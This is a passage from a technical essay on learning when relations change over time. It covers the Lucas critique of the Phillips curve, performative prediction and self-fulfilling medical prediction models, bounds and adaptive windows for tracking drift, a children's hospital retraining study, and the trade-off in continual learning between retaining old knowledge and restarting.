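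The most demanding test used wide swings. A pendulum released from 60° takes 7.1% longer per swing than one released from 10°, an effect barely visible in the training videos. Five models reproduced it after seeing two seconds of a correct swing. When they saw only a single picture of the pendulum at 60°, just one did, in three of four runs, and the model Hunyuan left the pendulum motionless in midair. A test with only single pictures would have suggested that Hunyuan had not learned how a pendulum moves. Li and colleagues therefore distinguish between learning a law, inferring the present state from an image, and predicting how that state changes.

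This result weakens the claim that video models only imitate similar cases, but it doesn't show that they now transfer well in general. *ACWM-Phys* (2026) used eight environments to test a video model that also takes actions as input. The model consistently did worse outside its training conditions, especially with moving cloth and other complex contact.

Building in more physics can help, but the benefit varies by system. *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (2026) compares a model that predicts visual features with one that also learns mechanics from correct states. Over 400 steps, the second model reduced a pendulum's average angle error from 51° to 13°, and from 65° to 3° for a pendulum with friction. The improvement came from using mechanics to calculate the next state, as the model predicted visual features no better than the first. For a double pendulum, whose motion can be chaotic,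 a comparison that isolated the built-in energy rules found that they reduced angle errors by only about 1% to 4%.

The lamp experiments also don't show whether the learned law would hold under different gravity. For small swings, a pendulum's period is 2π√(L/g), where L is its effective length and g is the strength of gravity. Li and colleagues varied L, including lengths outside the training range, but the lamps always swung under the Earth's gravity. On the Moon, the same lamp would take about two and a half times as long per swing. A model that had learned the Earth's value of g as a constant would get this wrong, just as the astronomer did when she used the Sun's constant for a heavier star.

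## Inflation, unemployment and predictions that change what they predict

Unlike planets, people often respond to a prediction, or to a policy based on one, and their response can undo the relation the prediction relied on. Economists encountered this problem with the relation between inflation and unemployment.

In 1958 A. W. Phillips reported that over almost a century, British wages had risen faster when unemployment was low. Two years later Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow drew a similar curve for American prices and described it as a menu from which a government could choose 3% unemployment with inflation of 4 to 5% a year, or stable prices with unemployment of 5 to 6%. They warned that the curve might shift over time, partly because expectations might change.

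The Phillips curve fitted American data well until the end of the 1960s and then seemed to disappear (Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues, 2015, *Criticizing the Lucas Critique*). Inflation reached 12% at the end of 1974 and more than 14% in early 1980, while unemployment rose to 9% in 1975. Models of the late 1960s had predicted that the United States could combine 4% inflation with lasting unemployment of 4%. The economists Robert Lucas and Thomas Sargent wrote in 1979 that, according to those models, the inflationary policies of the 1970s should have brought the lowest unemployment since the 1940s, but the country had its highest unemployment since the 1930s.

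### Expectations inside the relation

Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976) had explained how such a failure could happen. The relations that economists estimate reflect people's decisions. Those decisions depend on what people expect, and their expectations depend on policy. A change of policy will therefore change the relations that economists relied on to choose it.

Suppose that, in percentages,

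unemployment = 6 − ½ × (inflation − expected inflation)

and that everybody expects inflation of 2%. Unemployment is then 5% when inflation is 4%, and 4% when inflation is 6%. An economist who has no data on expectations will find that unemployment equals 7 minus half of inflation, and the formula will fit perfectly. If the government now aims for 6% inflation every year, unemployment falls to 4%, but only until people expect 6%. It then returns to 6% while inflation stays where it is. Getting back to 4% would take inflation of 10%, and that would work only until expectations caught up again. The economist's 7 contained the expected inflation of 2%, much as the astronomer's constant in the previous section contained the mass of the Sun. The difference is that the policy itself changed the hidden quantity.

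A model that Lucas published in 1972 explains why unexpected inflation would raise employment. A baker who sees the price of bread rise can't tell whether people want more bread or all prices are rising. Only higher demand for bread is a reason to bake more, so her response depends on how much of the rise she attributes to it. If the two kinds of price change have equal variance, her best guess is half of any unexpected rise. If erratic monetary policy makes the variance of general price changes nine times that of changes specific to bread, her best guess falls to a tenth. A government that keeps using surprise inflation to raise employment therefore also reduces the effect of a surprise of any given size.

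In general form, the models that Lucas criticised calculate the next state of the economy as

s_{t+1} = F(θ, z_t, s_t, noise)

where s is the present state, z is policy and θ is a set of numbers estimated from past data. To compare policies, economists changed z and kept θ. Lucas objected that θ depends on people's rules for making decisions, which change with the policy. He accepted that these models could forecast well in the short term, but argued that this was no evidence that they could evaluate a new policy. He also limited his own proposal. Economists can predict how people will respond to a new policy only if it is a rule that people understand, and no model can predict the effects of arbitrary, unannounced measures.

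### How much it mattered in practice

Most of the Keynesian economists Lucas criticised accepted his logic, and some of their predecessors had already discussed the problem. Jacob Marschak and Jan Tinbergen both wrote in the 1950s that a policy could change the structure of the economy, but they thought this seldom happened.

The dispute was mainly about how people form expectations. Lucas assumed rational expectations, meaning that people make the best forecasts they can with the information they have and so don't make systematic errors. Franco Modigliani replied that very few people know what money does, and that people might respond much more to news of a tax cut than to news about money supply growth. Lawrence Klein objected that economists who assumed rational expectations used the same data to infer the expectations and to estimate the rest of the model, without checking either. He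 wanted to study how people actually respond to policy changes. According to Goutsmedt and colleagues, the Keynesians also doubted that changes in behaviour explained the stagflation (high inflation with high unemployment) of the 1970s.

A test came in October 1979, when the Federal Reserve under Paul Volcker changed its policy to bring inflation down. Blanchard (1984), in *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation*, found little evidence that the change directly affected the Phillips curve, at least until 1982, but substantial evidence that it affected the relation between short-term and long-term interest rates. A plausible reason for the difference is that bond traders watch the central bank every day, while wages often depend on contracts that last for years.

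The Phillips curve has also shifted over longer periods. In *The Phillips Curve and the Lucas Critique*, Alogoskoufis and Smith examined British data from 1857 to 1987 and American data from 1892 to 1987. They found that the wage equations shifted substantially when the behaviour of inflation changed. The two main shifts coincided with the end of the classical gold standard in 1914 and the breakdown of the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates in the late 1960s. The two studies are compatible if wage-setters revise their expectations only after a new policy has lasted for some time. In that case, an old relation could still be useful for a year or two after a policy change, but not for choosing a permanent policy.

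Lucas's followers tried to base models on people's preferences and on technology, which they expected to stay the same under any policy. Economists still dispute whether policy affects what these models treat as fixed. Many of the models assume, for example, that a firm has a fixed chance of changing its prices in any given month. Critics doubt that this chance is independent of policy, since firms have more reason to revise prices often when inflation is high.

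### Haavelmo's car

Trygve Haavelmo had described the underlying problem in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944). Tests on a flat, dry road can establish a precise relation between the pressure on a car's throttle and the car's top speed. A driver can use this relation to reach a chosen speed, but it doesn't explain how the engine works, and it may fail as soon as some part of the car changes. Haavelmo said such a relation has little autonomy, because it holds only while many other relations hold. The laws of heat and friction that govern the engine have much more autonomy.

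Haavelmo took the idea from Ragnar Frisch, who had criticised Tinbergen's equations in 1938 for describing only how economic variables had moved together. Frisch thought autonomy was a matter of degree and that more autonomous relations were harder to observe. The inflation example shows one reason. While expectations stay at 2%, data on inflation and unemployment fit the simple formula perfectly and give no evidence of the more autonomous one.

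A relation with little autonomy can be an excellent basis for prediction as long as nobody disturbs the conditions it depends on, but using the relation may disturb those conditions. For instance, a driver who relies on the throttle tests to hold top speed for hours may overheat the engine, and the tests will no longer apply to the car. Similarly, lasting inflation changed the expectations that the trade-off between inflation and unemployment depended on. In Woodward's terms, the trade-off was invariant under brief, unexpected interventions but not under permanent ones.

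### Retraining on data that the model has changed

Machine-learning models can also change the outcomes they predict. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges a high interest rate to applicants who seem likely to default, which makes them more likely to default. Traffic forecasts change which roads people take, and crime forecasts can bring police to an area, which may deter crime there.

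Their theory writes D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when people act on a model with parameters θ. The model's error on its own data, which they call performative risk, is

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(Z; θ) for data Z drawn from D(θ)

where ℓ measures the error on a single case. The parameters appear twice, because changing the model changes both its predictions and the data that test them.

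Companies usually respond to changing data by retraining, which means fitting a new model to data collected while the old one was in use. A model is a stable point if retraining produces the same model. Formally, θ* is stable if no other θ has a lower average error on data from D(θ*).

For example, suppose a model makes the same prediction for everyone, and the average outcome is then 10 + 0.5 × the prediction. Each retraining sets the next prediction to that average. The table starts from a prediction of 0 and compares this case with one in which the prediction affects the outcome more strongly.

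| Times retrained | Prediction if the outcome averages 10 + 0.5 × prediction | Prediction if the outcome averages 10 + 1.2 × prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 22 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 36.4 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 53.7 |
| Eventually | 20 | Grows without limit |

In the first case, each round halves the prediction's distance from 20, where the prediction and the average outcome agree. The second case also has a stable point, at −50, but each round increases the prediction's distance from it by 20%.

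Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a unique stable point if

ε < γ/β

The sensitivity ε is the greatest distance that the data distribution moves per unit of change in the parameters. Distance here means the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The numbers γ and β describe the error measure. A large γ means the error rises steeply on both sides of its minimum, so the best model is clearly defined. A small β means the error's slope changes only gradually when the data or the parameters change. For squared error in the example, γ and β are both 2, so the condition requires ε to be below 1. In the first case ε is 0.5, and in the second it is 1.2.

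If the response to a prediction is abrupt, there may be no stable point. Suppose drivers avoid a road whenever an app predicts a traffic jam there and fill it whenever the app predicts none. Every forecast is then wrong, and an app that retrains on the latest data will keep switching between the two forecasts forever.

### Why a stable point need not be a good one

A stable model is the best one for the data it produces, but another model might produce data that are easier to predict. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a coin's bias depends on a visible feature and also moves towards the prediction. With one choice of numbers, the stable model predicts heads with 75% probability for one value of the feature, and the coin does land heads 75% of the time. The model's average squared error is 0.188. A model that predicts 83% raises the true rate to only 77%, so its prediction is wrong,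 but its error is lower, at 0.183, because a more biased coin is easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable and the best models are close together when ε is small and the error measure is well behaved.

Even the most accurate model may be bad for the people it describes. Suppose the numbers in the table are the percentages of borrowers who default. If a bank treated everybody as safe and charged the lowest rate, 10% would default. A bank that keeps retraining its model ends up correctly predicting that 20% will default. Following the model has then doubled the number of defaults compared with charging everybody the lowest rate.

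The same can happen in medicine. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all patients with end-stage cancer. To spare some of them the side effects, the hospital decides to treat only those for whom a model predicts the longest survival. The model uses each tumour's growth rate, and patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner. But these tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws the treatment from the patients it helps.

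The next table uses invented numbers for a group of patients, half of whom have fast-growing tumours. As in the X-ray study, the AUC measures how well the model ranks patients.

| | Everybody treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month survival, slow-growing tumours | 60% | 60% |
| Six-month survival, fast-growing tumours | 40% | 20% |
| Six-month survival, all patients | 50% | 40% |
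| The model's AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The model ranks patients better after the change because the new policy widened the gap between the two groups. If the hospital had treated only the fast-growing tumours, it would have kept survival at 50% with half as many treatments, and the AUC would have stayed at 0.60. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found that harmful policies could raise the AUC by more than 0.1, and that such policies could occur without extreme treatment effects.

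Checking calibration, by comparing predicted with actual rates, would reveal that something had changed, because the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% now survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in this simple setting, a model can remain calibrated after deployment only if using it changes no treatment that affects outcomes. But if the hospital retrains the model, the new one will predict 20%, recommend the same treatments and be calibrated from then on. The new model still harms patients, although it is a stable point in the sense of Perdomo and colleagues.

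A model's accuracy can also fall because the model is helping. Suppose that half of a clinic's patients have a 30% risk of a heart attack and the other half a 10% risk. If a model identifies the first group and treatment lowers their risk to 12%, its AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.53. A clinic that judged the model by its accuracy would withdraw it while it was helping to prevent heart attacks. Van Amsterdam and colleagues note that American and European regulators focus on predictive performance in their guidance on monitoring such models. They recommend a trial that gives the model to randomly chosen care-givers and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other care-givers' patients.

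Harmful predictions can also remove the evidence against them. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes a hypothetical rule that denies ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to patients with less than a 10% chance of survival. If the rule excludes people who have had a stem-cell transplant, their survival may get worse because they no longer receive the treatment. If the machines later improve, nobody will find out that these patients could now benefit, because the data no longer include any who were treated, which is a loss of coverage in the terms used for covariate shift.

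*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and looking for patients whom doctors treated despite a poor forecast. These cases would supply some of the missing data on how patients with poor forecasts fare when treated. But their doctors may have had reasons for hope that aren't in the records, and the data would then overstate how much treatment helps other patients with poor forecasts.

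### A stable response in place of stable data

One solution is to predict something that the model's use doesn't change. In the radiotherapy example, the hospital could estimate each patient's survival with and without treatment. The two rates for fast-growing tumours, 40% and 20%, are the same under either policy, and the hospital can use them to decide whom to treat. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024), in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems*, consider a model that predicts what would happen if nobody used it. Under certain conditions this model is a stable point, but it does not minimise performative risk, because its forecasts are wrong for patients whose treatment it changes. Both approaches follow Haavelmo's advice to look for a more autonomous relation. They still require data on patients whose treatment did not depend on the model, or assumptions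 that substitute for such data.

If a learner is judged by its own model's outcomes, it has to transfer its knowledge to an environment that it helps to create. Liu, Chen and Wei (2021), in *Induced Domain Adaptation*, use the example of a loan applicant with $40,000 of debt and $20,000 of savings. The bank's model penalises debt twice as heavily as it rewards savings, so she uses her savings to pay off half the debt. Her score rises, though her net wealth is the same. The paper shows that the usual bound on target error, the source error plus d/2 plus λ, still holds when the model causes the shift. But the target inputs don't exist until the bank uses the model, so the bank can't measure d beforehand, and each model it considers has a different target.

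Zaichyk (2025), in *Learning under Distributional Drift*, asks how well a learner's past performance predicts its performance at the next step when its own actions move the distribution. A system that recommends videos, for instance, changes what its users like while it is learning what they like. The paper measures each movement by how easily a statistician could tell the old distribution from the new one, and separates the part that the learner causes from change that would happen anyway. If C is the sum of all movements over T steps, the expected gap between past and next-step performance is at most of the order of

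1/√T + C/T

The first term is the ordinary error from a limited sample, and the second is the average movement per step. Ignoring constants, the first term is 0.01 after 10,000 steps. If the distribution keeps moving by 0.05 per step, collecting more data will hardly help. Zaichyk also proves that no better bound of this form is possible in general, and that effects as large as the second term can be impossible to detect from the performance record alone.

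A learner can control part of this movement. If it changes less with each update, it shifts the distribution less and less, as in the first case of the retraining example. But a learner that adjusts to every temporary fluctuation can keep the distribution moving indefinitely.

Perdomo and colleagues allow the data to change, but assume that the map D(·) is fixed, so that using the same model at two different times produces the same distribution of data. A bank that learned how borrowers respond to one model could then use this knowledge to choose the next. But if borrowers learn to game the model, or hear about it from one another, using it a second time will have a different effect.

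The assumption fails for inflation. In the example, a policy of 6% inflation gives 4% unemployment at first and 6% later. If the description of the economy includes expected inflation, the same formula holds in both periods and the response is stable again. An economist still has to know how people revise their expectations. Lucas wanted to derive this from people's goals and information, while Klein wanted to measure it. The same choice exists in machine learning. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) explains that many models of strategic behaviour start from what people want, whereas performative prediction assumes only that they respond smoothly. The second assumption is weaker and so more likely to be true, but it isn't enough to predict the response to an untried model.

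## How slowly a rule must drift for recent data to remain useful

Many relations change even when nobody acts on a prediction. Populations age, vocabulary shifts and sensors wear out, often so slowly that last month's data are still useful. A learner can do without stationarity if it relies on recent data and the relation changes slowly enough. How slow the change must be depends on how noisy the data are and how fast they arrive.

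### How many days to average

Suppose a quantity rises by Δ a day, and each day brings one reading whose random error has standard deviation σ. A learner estimates today's value by averaging the last n readings. Averaging reduces the noise, which contributes σ²/n to the squared error. But the readings are on average about n/2 days old, so the average lags behind today's value by about Δn/2. The expected squared error is therefore about

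σ²/n + Δ²n²/4

Adding one more day lowers the first term by about σ²/n² and raises the second by about Δ²n/2. The error is smallest where these are equal, at

n = (2σ²/Δ²)^(1/3)

With σ = 1 and Δ = 0.01, the best window is 27 days and the typical error (the square root of the expected squared error) is 0.24. If the drift is ten times slower, the best window is 126 days and the error is 0.11.

| Days averaged | Typical error if Δ = 0.01 | Typical error if Δ = 0.001 |
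|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 27 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| 126 | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| 365 | 1.83 | 0.19 |

At the faster rate, averaging a whole year of readings gives a larger error than using today's reading alone, which has an error of 1. After 100 days the quantity has moved by as much as the noise in a single reading, so including readings that old makes the average less accurate. Without drift, the error would approach zero as readings accumulated, but with drift the error of the best average stays at 0.24 however many years the learner observes. Taking 100 readings a day reduces that error to 0.05 and shortens the best window to about six days.

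A learner who knew that the rise was steady could fit a straight line instead, and a longer record would help again. The limit on precision is unavoidable only if the direction of change is unpredictable. Suppose the daily steps are random, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.01. Upward and downward steps partly cancel, so the best window lengthens to 173 days, and the error is 0.11. If the steps and the noise are normally distributed, no method can reduce the error below about 0.10.

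### Learning a classifier while the rule moves

Helmbold and Long (1994), in *Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements*, illustrate the same problem for classifiers with Rip van Winkle, who slept for 20 years and woke to a world he no longer understood. They ask how long he could have slept at a time and still kept up with the world's changes. Each time he wakes, he sees an input, predicts its label and then learns the correct one. The inputs always come from the same distribution and the labels contain no noise, but between examples the rule may change the labels of a share Δ of inputs.

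Helmbold and Long's method uses only the most recent examples and picks the classifier that disagrees with the fewest of them. With m examples, it could learn an unchanging rule to an error of roughly d/m, where d is the VC dimension, the measure of how flexible a set of classifiers is that the impossibility proofs used. Over those m examples, a drifting rule can move by up to mΔ. Choosing m to balance these two quantities gives an error of about √(dΔ). They prove that, apart from a logarithmic factor, this is the best possible error for classifiers that divide the inputs with a flat boundary or a box.

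*Learning with a Slowly Changing Distribution* (Bartlett, 1992) studied drift in the distribution of examples, including cases where inputs and labels change together. *On the Complexity of Learning from Drifting Distributions* (Barve and Long) found nearly matching upper and lower limits on how much drift a learner can tolerate. It measures each change by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. The table leaves out constant and logarithmic factors.

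| What drifts | Labels | Meaning of ε | Drift per example that a learner can tolerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule | Without noise | Error | ε²/d |
| The inputs | Without noise | Error | ε²/d |
| Inputs and labels together | Possibly noisy | Error beyond that of the best available classifier | ε³/d |

Halving the error requires drift four times slower in the first two cases and eight times slower in the third. For a set of classifiers with d = 10 and noisy labels, a learner can stay within 10 percentage points of the best classifier if the drift is at most about one in 10,000 per example, using a window of 1,000 examples. To stay within one point, the drift can be only one in 10 million, and the window grows to 100,000 examples. These figures ignore constants, so they show how fast the requirement tightens but don't give the limit for a particular system.

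If either the inputs or the rule drifts, knowing that the other stays fixed helps little. According to *Tracking a Drifting Concept in a Changing Environment* (1998), a learner facing slow drift in both can come within a logarithmic factor of the best error achievable when only one drifts.

The calculation for the noisy case is the same as for the daily readings. With r examples, noise contributes about √(d/r) to the error and drift contributes about rΔ, so the best window is about (d/Δ²)^(1/3) examples and the resulting error is about (dΔ)^(1/3). The proofs assume that the examples are independent, that the learner receives every label, and that the rule never drifts by more than Δ in one step. The learner also has to know Δ to choose the window.

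### Choosing the window from the data

In practice, nobody knows Δ in advance, and it is hard to measure directly because each distribution may supply only one example before it changes. *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (Hanneke, Kanade and Yang, 2015) gives a method that adapts to a varying rate of drift, but it requires that one of the available classifiers make no errors. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) removes this restriction with a method that doesn't estimate the drift.

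Their algorithm starts with the latest example and keeps doubling the window. At each stage, it compares the latest r examples with the latest 2r. If the difference is small enough to be noise, it doubles the window again, and otherwise it stops and keeps r. For the daily readings with Δ = 0.01, the comparison looks like this:

| r | Expected difference between the averages of r and 2r readings | Standard deviation of that difference from noise |
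|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| 32 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| 64 | 0.32 | 0.09 |

A learner that stops when the difference exceeds two standard deviations would usually stop at 64 days. Its error would be 0.34, compared with 0.24 for a learner that knew the drift rate and used 27 days. For classifiers, the algorithm looks for the classifier whose error rates on the two samples differ most. It can find this classifier by flipping the labels of the newer half and training as usual, though for many kinds of classifier this training problem is too hard to solve exactly.

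Mazzetto and Upfal prove that the resulting error is within a constant factor of what the best window would guarantee. The constants are large, since the proof multiplies the noise term by 21, so the result is a better guide to how the error scales than to its size. The method can also do much better than one that relies on a known Δ. If the rule doesn't drift, the method keeps using more data and its error keeps falling. If the rule moves back and forth, changing by Δ at each step but staying within Δ of its present form, old examples remain useful. A method that adds up the steps discards those examples and can only guarantee an error of about Δ^(1/3), while the adaptive method achieves about Δ. For Δ = 0.001, these errors are 0.1 and 0.001, ignoring constants.

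Later methods use the data more fully. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) also estimates the noise from the sample, which gives tighter guarantees when the distribution is simple. In *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2025), Baby, Tang and colleagues split the record of readings into wavelets, patterns of different lengths and positions, and discard those too weak to distinguish from noise, so they don't have to choose a window. With the simplest wavelets, this method matches the guarantee of Mazzetto and Upfal. More elaborate wavelets can describe a smooth trend with a few numbers. They gave better estimates in experiments, though Baby and colleagues do not prove that they always will.

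### Sudden breaks

A limit on the size of every step excludes sudden jumps, which need different treatment. Suppose the quantity jumps by 1 every 100 days and stays constant in between, so its average speed is still 0.01 a day. If someone announces each jump, the learner can discard the old readings and start again. Its error is 1 on the first day and 0.1 on the hundredth. Its average squared error over the 100 days is about the same as with steady drift, but is concentrated in the days after the jump.

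The learner usually has to detect the break on its own. A jump of 1 takes about nine readings to detect, if detection requires their average to differ from the old level by three standard errors. A jump of 0.1 takes about 900, but does less harm in the meantime. *The Window Dilemma* (2026) notes that fast changes call for short windows and slow ones for long windows, and that most drift detection methods leave the choice of window length to the user. It adds that a detector without labels can detect changes in P(x) but not in P(y∣x), so it can miss a concept shift completely.

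Temporary fluctuations make it harder to choose how much recent data to use. *Adapting to Decision-Relevant Non-Stationarity in Decentralized Heterogeneous Bandits* (2026) simulates learners that repeatedly choose between options whose payoffs rise and fall in cycles. Occasionally, a different option becomes the best on average. Learners using a short fixed window switched to it quickly but also mistook cycles for lasting changes. A long fixed window prevented those mistakes but made the learners slow to switch. A doubling window prevented them as well as the long one did and reacted 27% faster.

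### Six years of visits to a children's hospital

Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, measured how a model's performance changed over time at Perth Children's Hospital in Australia. The model estimates each emergency patient's chance of admission from what the triage nurse records on arrival. The data cover 409,307 visits from July 2018 to June 2024. They trained the model on the first year, then tested it on the next five in order, retraining it at different intervals. They measured how well it ranked patients by chance of admission (the AUC) and the average daily difference between predicted and actual admissions (the bed error). The hospital admitted about 38 patients a day.

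| Retraining | Average AUC | Average bed error |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 0.843 | 2.6 |
| Monthly | 0.844 | 2.7 |
| Every three months | 0.842 | 3.7 |
| Yearly | 0.837 | 4.1 |
| Every two years | 0.831 | 3.9 |
| Never | 0.822 | 7.7 |

The model that was never retrained had an AUC of 0.852 in 2019 and 0.799 in 2024. Over the same period, its bed error rose from 2.7 to 10.6 because it increasingly predicted too few admissions. It still ranked patients fairly well long after its probabilities had become useless for planning beds. The share of patients admitted rose only from 19.7% to 20.9%, which accounts for about two beds a day. Most of the error must therefore have come from changes in the patients' records or in how those records related to admission.

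The decline was uneven. The data changed modestly until January 2022 and then markedly, at about the time of Western Australia's largest wave of COVID-19. This may be why yearly retraining was no better than retraining every two years, since a model trained just before an abrupt change is soon out of date. Weekly retraining handled the change well, with a bed error of only 2.2 in the first quarter of 2022. Its highest quarterly error was 5.0, in the third quarter of 2021, when the number of visits varied most from day to day, and retraining cannot remove that kind of noise.

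Models lose accuracy at very different rates as their training data gets older. In *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, a Hong Kong study, a model trained on patients from 2008 predicted deaths in 2018 with an AUC of 0.852, compared with 0.878 for one trained on patients from 2017. Detectors of malicious Android apps lose accuracy much faster, partly because the apps' developers try to evade them. *LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors trained on apps from 2013 and 2014. The best one's F1 score, which combines the share of malicious apps found with the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 97 out of 100 on apps from the same years to 59 on apps from 2016 and 2017. It averaged 47 on apps from 2018 to 2025, with large differences between years.

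How fast a model loses accuracy also depends on which features it uses. *Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) compared many kinds of network on school photographs, product reviews and scientific abstracts spread over years or decades. Networks that picked out small, highly informative details were the most accurate on data from their own period, but their accuracy fell fastest over time. Pretrained networks that relied on coarser features were less accurate at first and lost accuracy more slowly.

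### What local stability requires

Someone can learn and use a law that changes, as long as it changes slowly compared with the rate at which evidence arrives. In the example of daily readings, keeping the typical error below e requires a drift of at most about 0.77e³/σ² per reading. For an error of 0.1 with σ = 1, that is about 0.0008. A law that changes over a century is stable enough for someone who measures it every day, but perhaps not for someone who measures it once a decade.

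The limit on change must also hold for as long as the learner uses its estimate. If the drift stays at or below 0.01 a day, the estimate's error can grow by at most 0.3 over the next 30 days. If the drift exceeds that limit tomorrow, the estimate may be useless. Adaptive windows still need this condition, because Mazzetto and Upfal's guarantee covers the distribution that produced the latest example but not the one that will produce the next.

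This seems to raise Hume's problem again, this time about how often the rule changes. Suppose a quantity has gone 1,000 days without a break. If breaks are independent and equally likely every day, we can say with 95% confidence that the daily chance is below 0.3%, which puts the chance of a break in the next 30 days below 9%. But this calculation assumes that the daily chance stays constant. Assuming instead that it changes slowly would need support too. If the next rule may be unrelated to all earlier ones, past data can't help predict it. Helmbold and Long give the example of a world that decides by a coin toss whether every label is 0 or 1, where no learner can expect to be right more than half the time.

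The best reply is that the assumption about drift can be much rougher than the knowledge it supports. A learner who expects a drift of 0.01 a day when the true rate is 0.02 will average 27 days instead of the ideal 17, and its error will be 0.33 instead of 0.30. Only a large mistake increases the error much. If the true drift is 0.1, the same learner's error is 1.37 instead of 0.51. A rough limit on drift is often easy to defend on other grounds. For example, we know that children's bodies do not change much from one generation to the next, and that a hospital can change its admission policy overnight. This defence still leaves the regress that Sober accepted.

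A learner that keeps receiving data also doesn't need the limit on drift to hold all the time. After a break, it will be wrong for a while, but it can recover if the new conditions last long enough for it to learn them. The reply is therefore convincing when breaks are rare and temporary errors are tolerable. It is much weaker when a model must work for years without retraining or when a single failure would be disastrous.

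In *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026) use hospital records to predict suicide risk with a model meant to last without retraining. They assume that future relations between records and risk will be roughly mixtures of past and present ones, and choose the model that does best in the worst plausible mixture. This could protect the model if older patterns return, but a coding system no hospital has used before may produce relations outside all of these mixtures.

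In Perth, a limit on change estimated from records through 2021 would probably have failed within weeks. Monthly retraining still kept the predictions useful, without anyone having to foresee the break.

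## Learning when the task keeps changing

When a relation changes abruptly, a learner can keep what it knew before or discard it. Research on continual learning, in which a model learns from a sequence of tasks, has mostly tried to keep earlier knowledge. Its founding problem is catastrophic forgetting. Cossu, Giannini and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning*, give the example of a neural network that learns to recognise the handwritten digits 0 and 1, then trains only on 2 and 3, and so on up to 8 and 9. By the end, its accuracy on the earlier digits is almost zero.

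Forgetting the old digits is a failure only if they come back. Lanzillota, Samiei and colleagues argue in *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026) that methods for preventing forgetting assume future tasks will resemble past ones, and that when they don't, retaining old knowledge can make a learner worse at its current task.

### Keeping everything or starting again

The comparison is between two extremes, a joint learner and a restarting learner. The joint learner trains on a mixture of the current task and all earlier ones, in proportion to how long each lasted, and keeps its weights from task to task. The restarting learner trains only on the current task and resets its weights to a random starting point whenever the task changes. Both are told when the task changes, and both make the same number of updates with the same number of examples. The joint learner also has to store all the old data,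 but the comparison does not account for this storage.

The measure is the average lifelong error, which is the learner's expected error on a new example from the current task, averaged over every step of its life. Once a task ends, errors on it don't count unless it returns. Lanzillota and colleagues accept that this measure doesn't suit every purpose. A hospital may want a model to recognise a disease that it last saw ten years ago, even if remembering it slightly lowers accuracy on today's patients.

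### Faster learning and lasting bias

Past experience has two effects on a new task. It usually gives the learner a better start, so that it makes fewer errors while it is still learning. But the joint learner also has to fit all the old tasks, so it may settle on a compromise that is worse for the current task than what the restarting learner eventually finds. This lasting bias is the difference between their errors once both have finished learning. The average benefit of the past per step is therefore

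benefit = (total error saved while learning) / (length of the task) − lasting bias

As an invented example, suppose that the better start reduces error by 240 units per task, where one unit is an error of 1 on a single step, and that the lasting bias adds 0.08 units per step. The added error cancels the reduction after 240 / 0.08 = 3,000 steps, which is the critical task duration. In longer tasks, what was learned from earlier tasks increases the total error.

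| Length of each task | Saving per step | Lasting bias | Benefit of the past |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 3,000 steps | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 6,000 steps | 0.04 | 0.08 | −0.04 |
| 12,000 steps | 0.02 | 0.08 | −0.06 |

The table assumes that both learners finish learning within the first 1,000 steps, but Lanzillota and colleagues prove that a critical duration exists under weaker conditions. The lasting bias must be positive on average, and each learner's error must settle fast enough that its total excess error grows more slowly than the task's length. If the bias is zero, the benefit shrinks towards zero as tasks get longer but never becomes negative.

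### Photographs, unrelated images and robot tasks

Lanzillota and colleagues tested the two learners on photographs from 2004 to 2014 in date order, on five unrelated image collections (cars, aircraft, textures, dishes and pets), and on ten tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as closing a drawer. The table gives average accuracy for the images and average success rate for the robot, both measured on the current task.

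| Tasks | Joint learner | Restarting learner | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, 2004–2014 | 0.681 | 0.465 | 0.216 |
| Five unrelated image collections | 0.430 | 0.470 | −0.040 |
| Ten robot tasks | 0.274 | 0.514 | −0.240 |

The photographs changed slowly, so old ones remained useful. Giving each task more training steps reduced the advantage but did not reverse it.

| Steps per task | Joint learner | Restarting learner | Difference |
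|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.681 | 0.465 | 0.216 |
| 6,000 | 0.713 | 0.562 | 0.151 |
| 9,000 | 0.720 | 0.610 | 0.110 |
| 12,000 | 0.732 | 0.641 | 0.091 |

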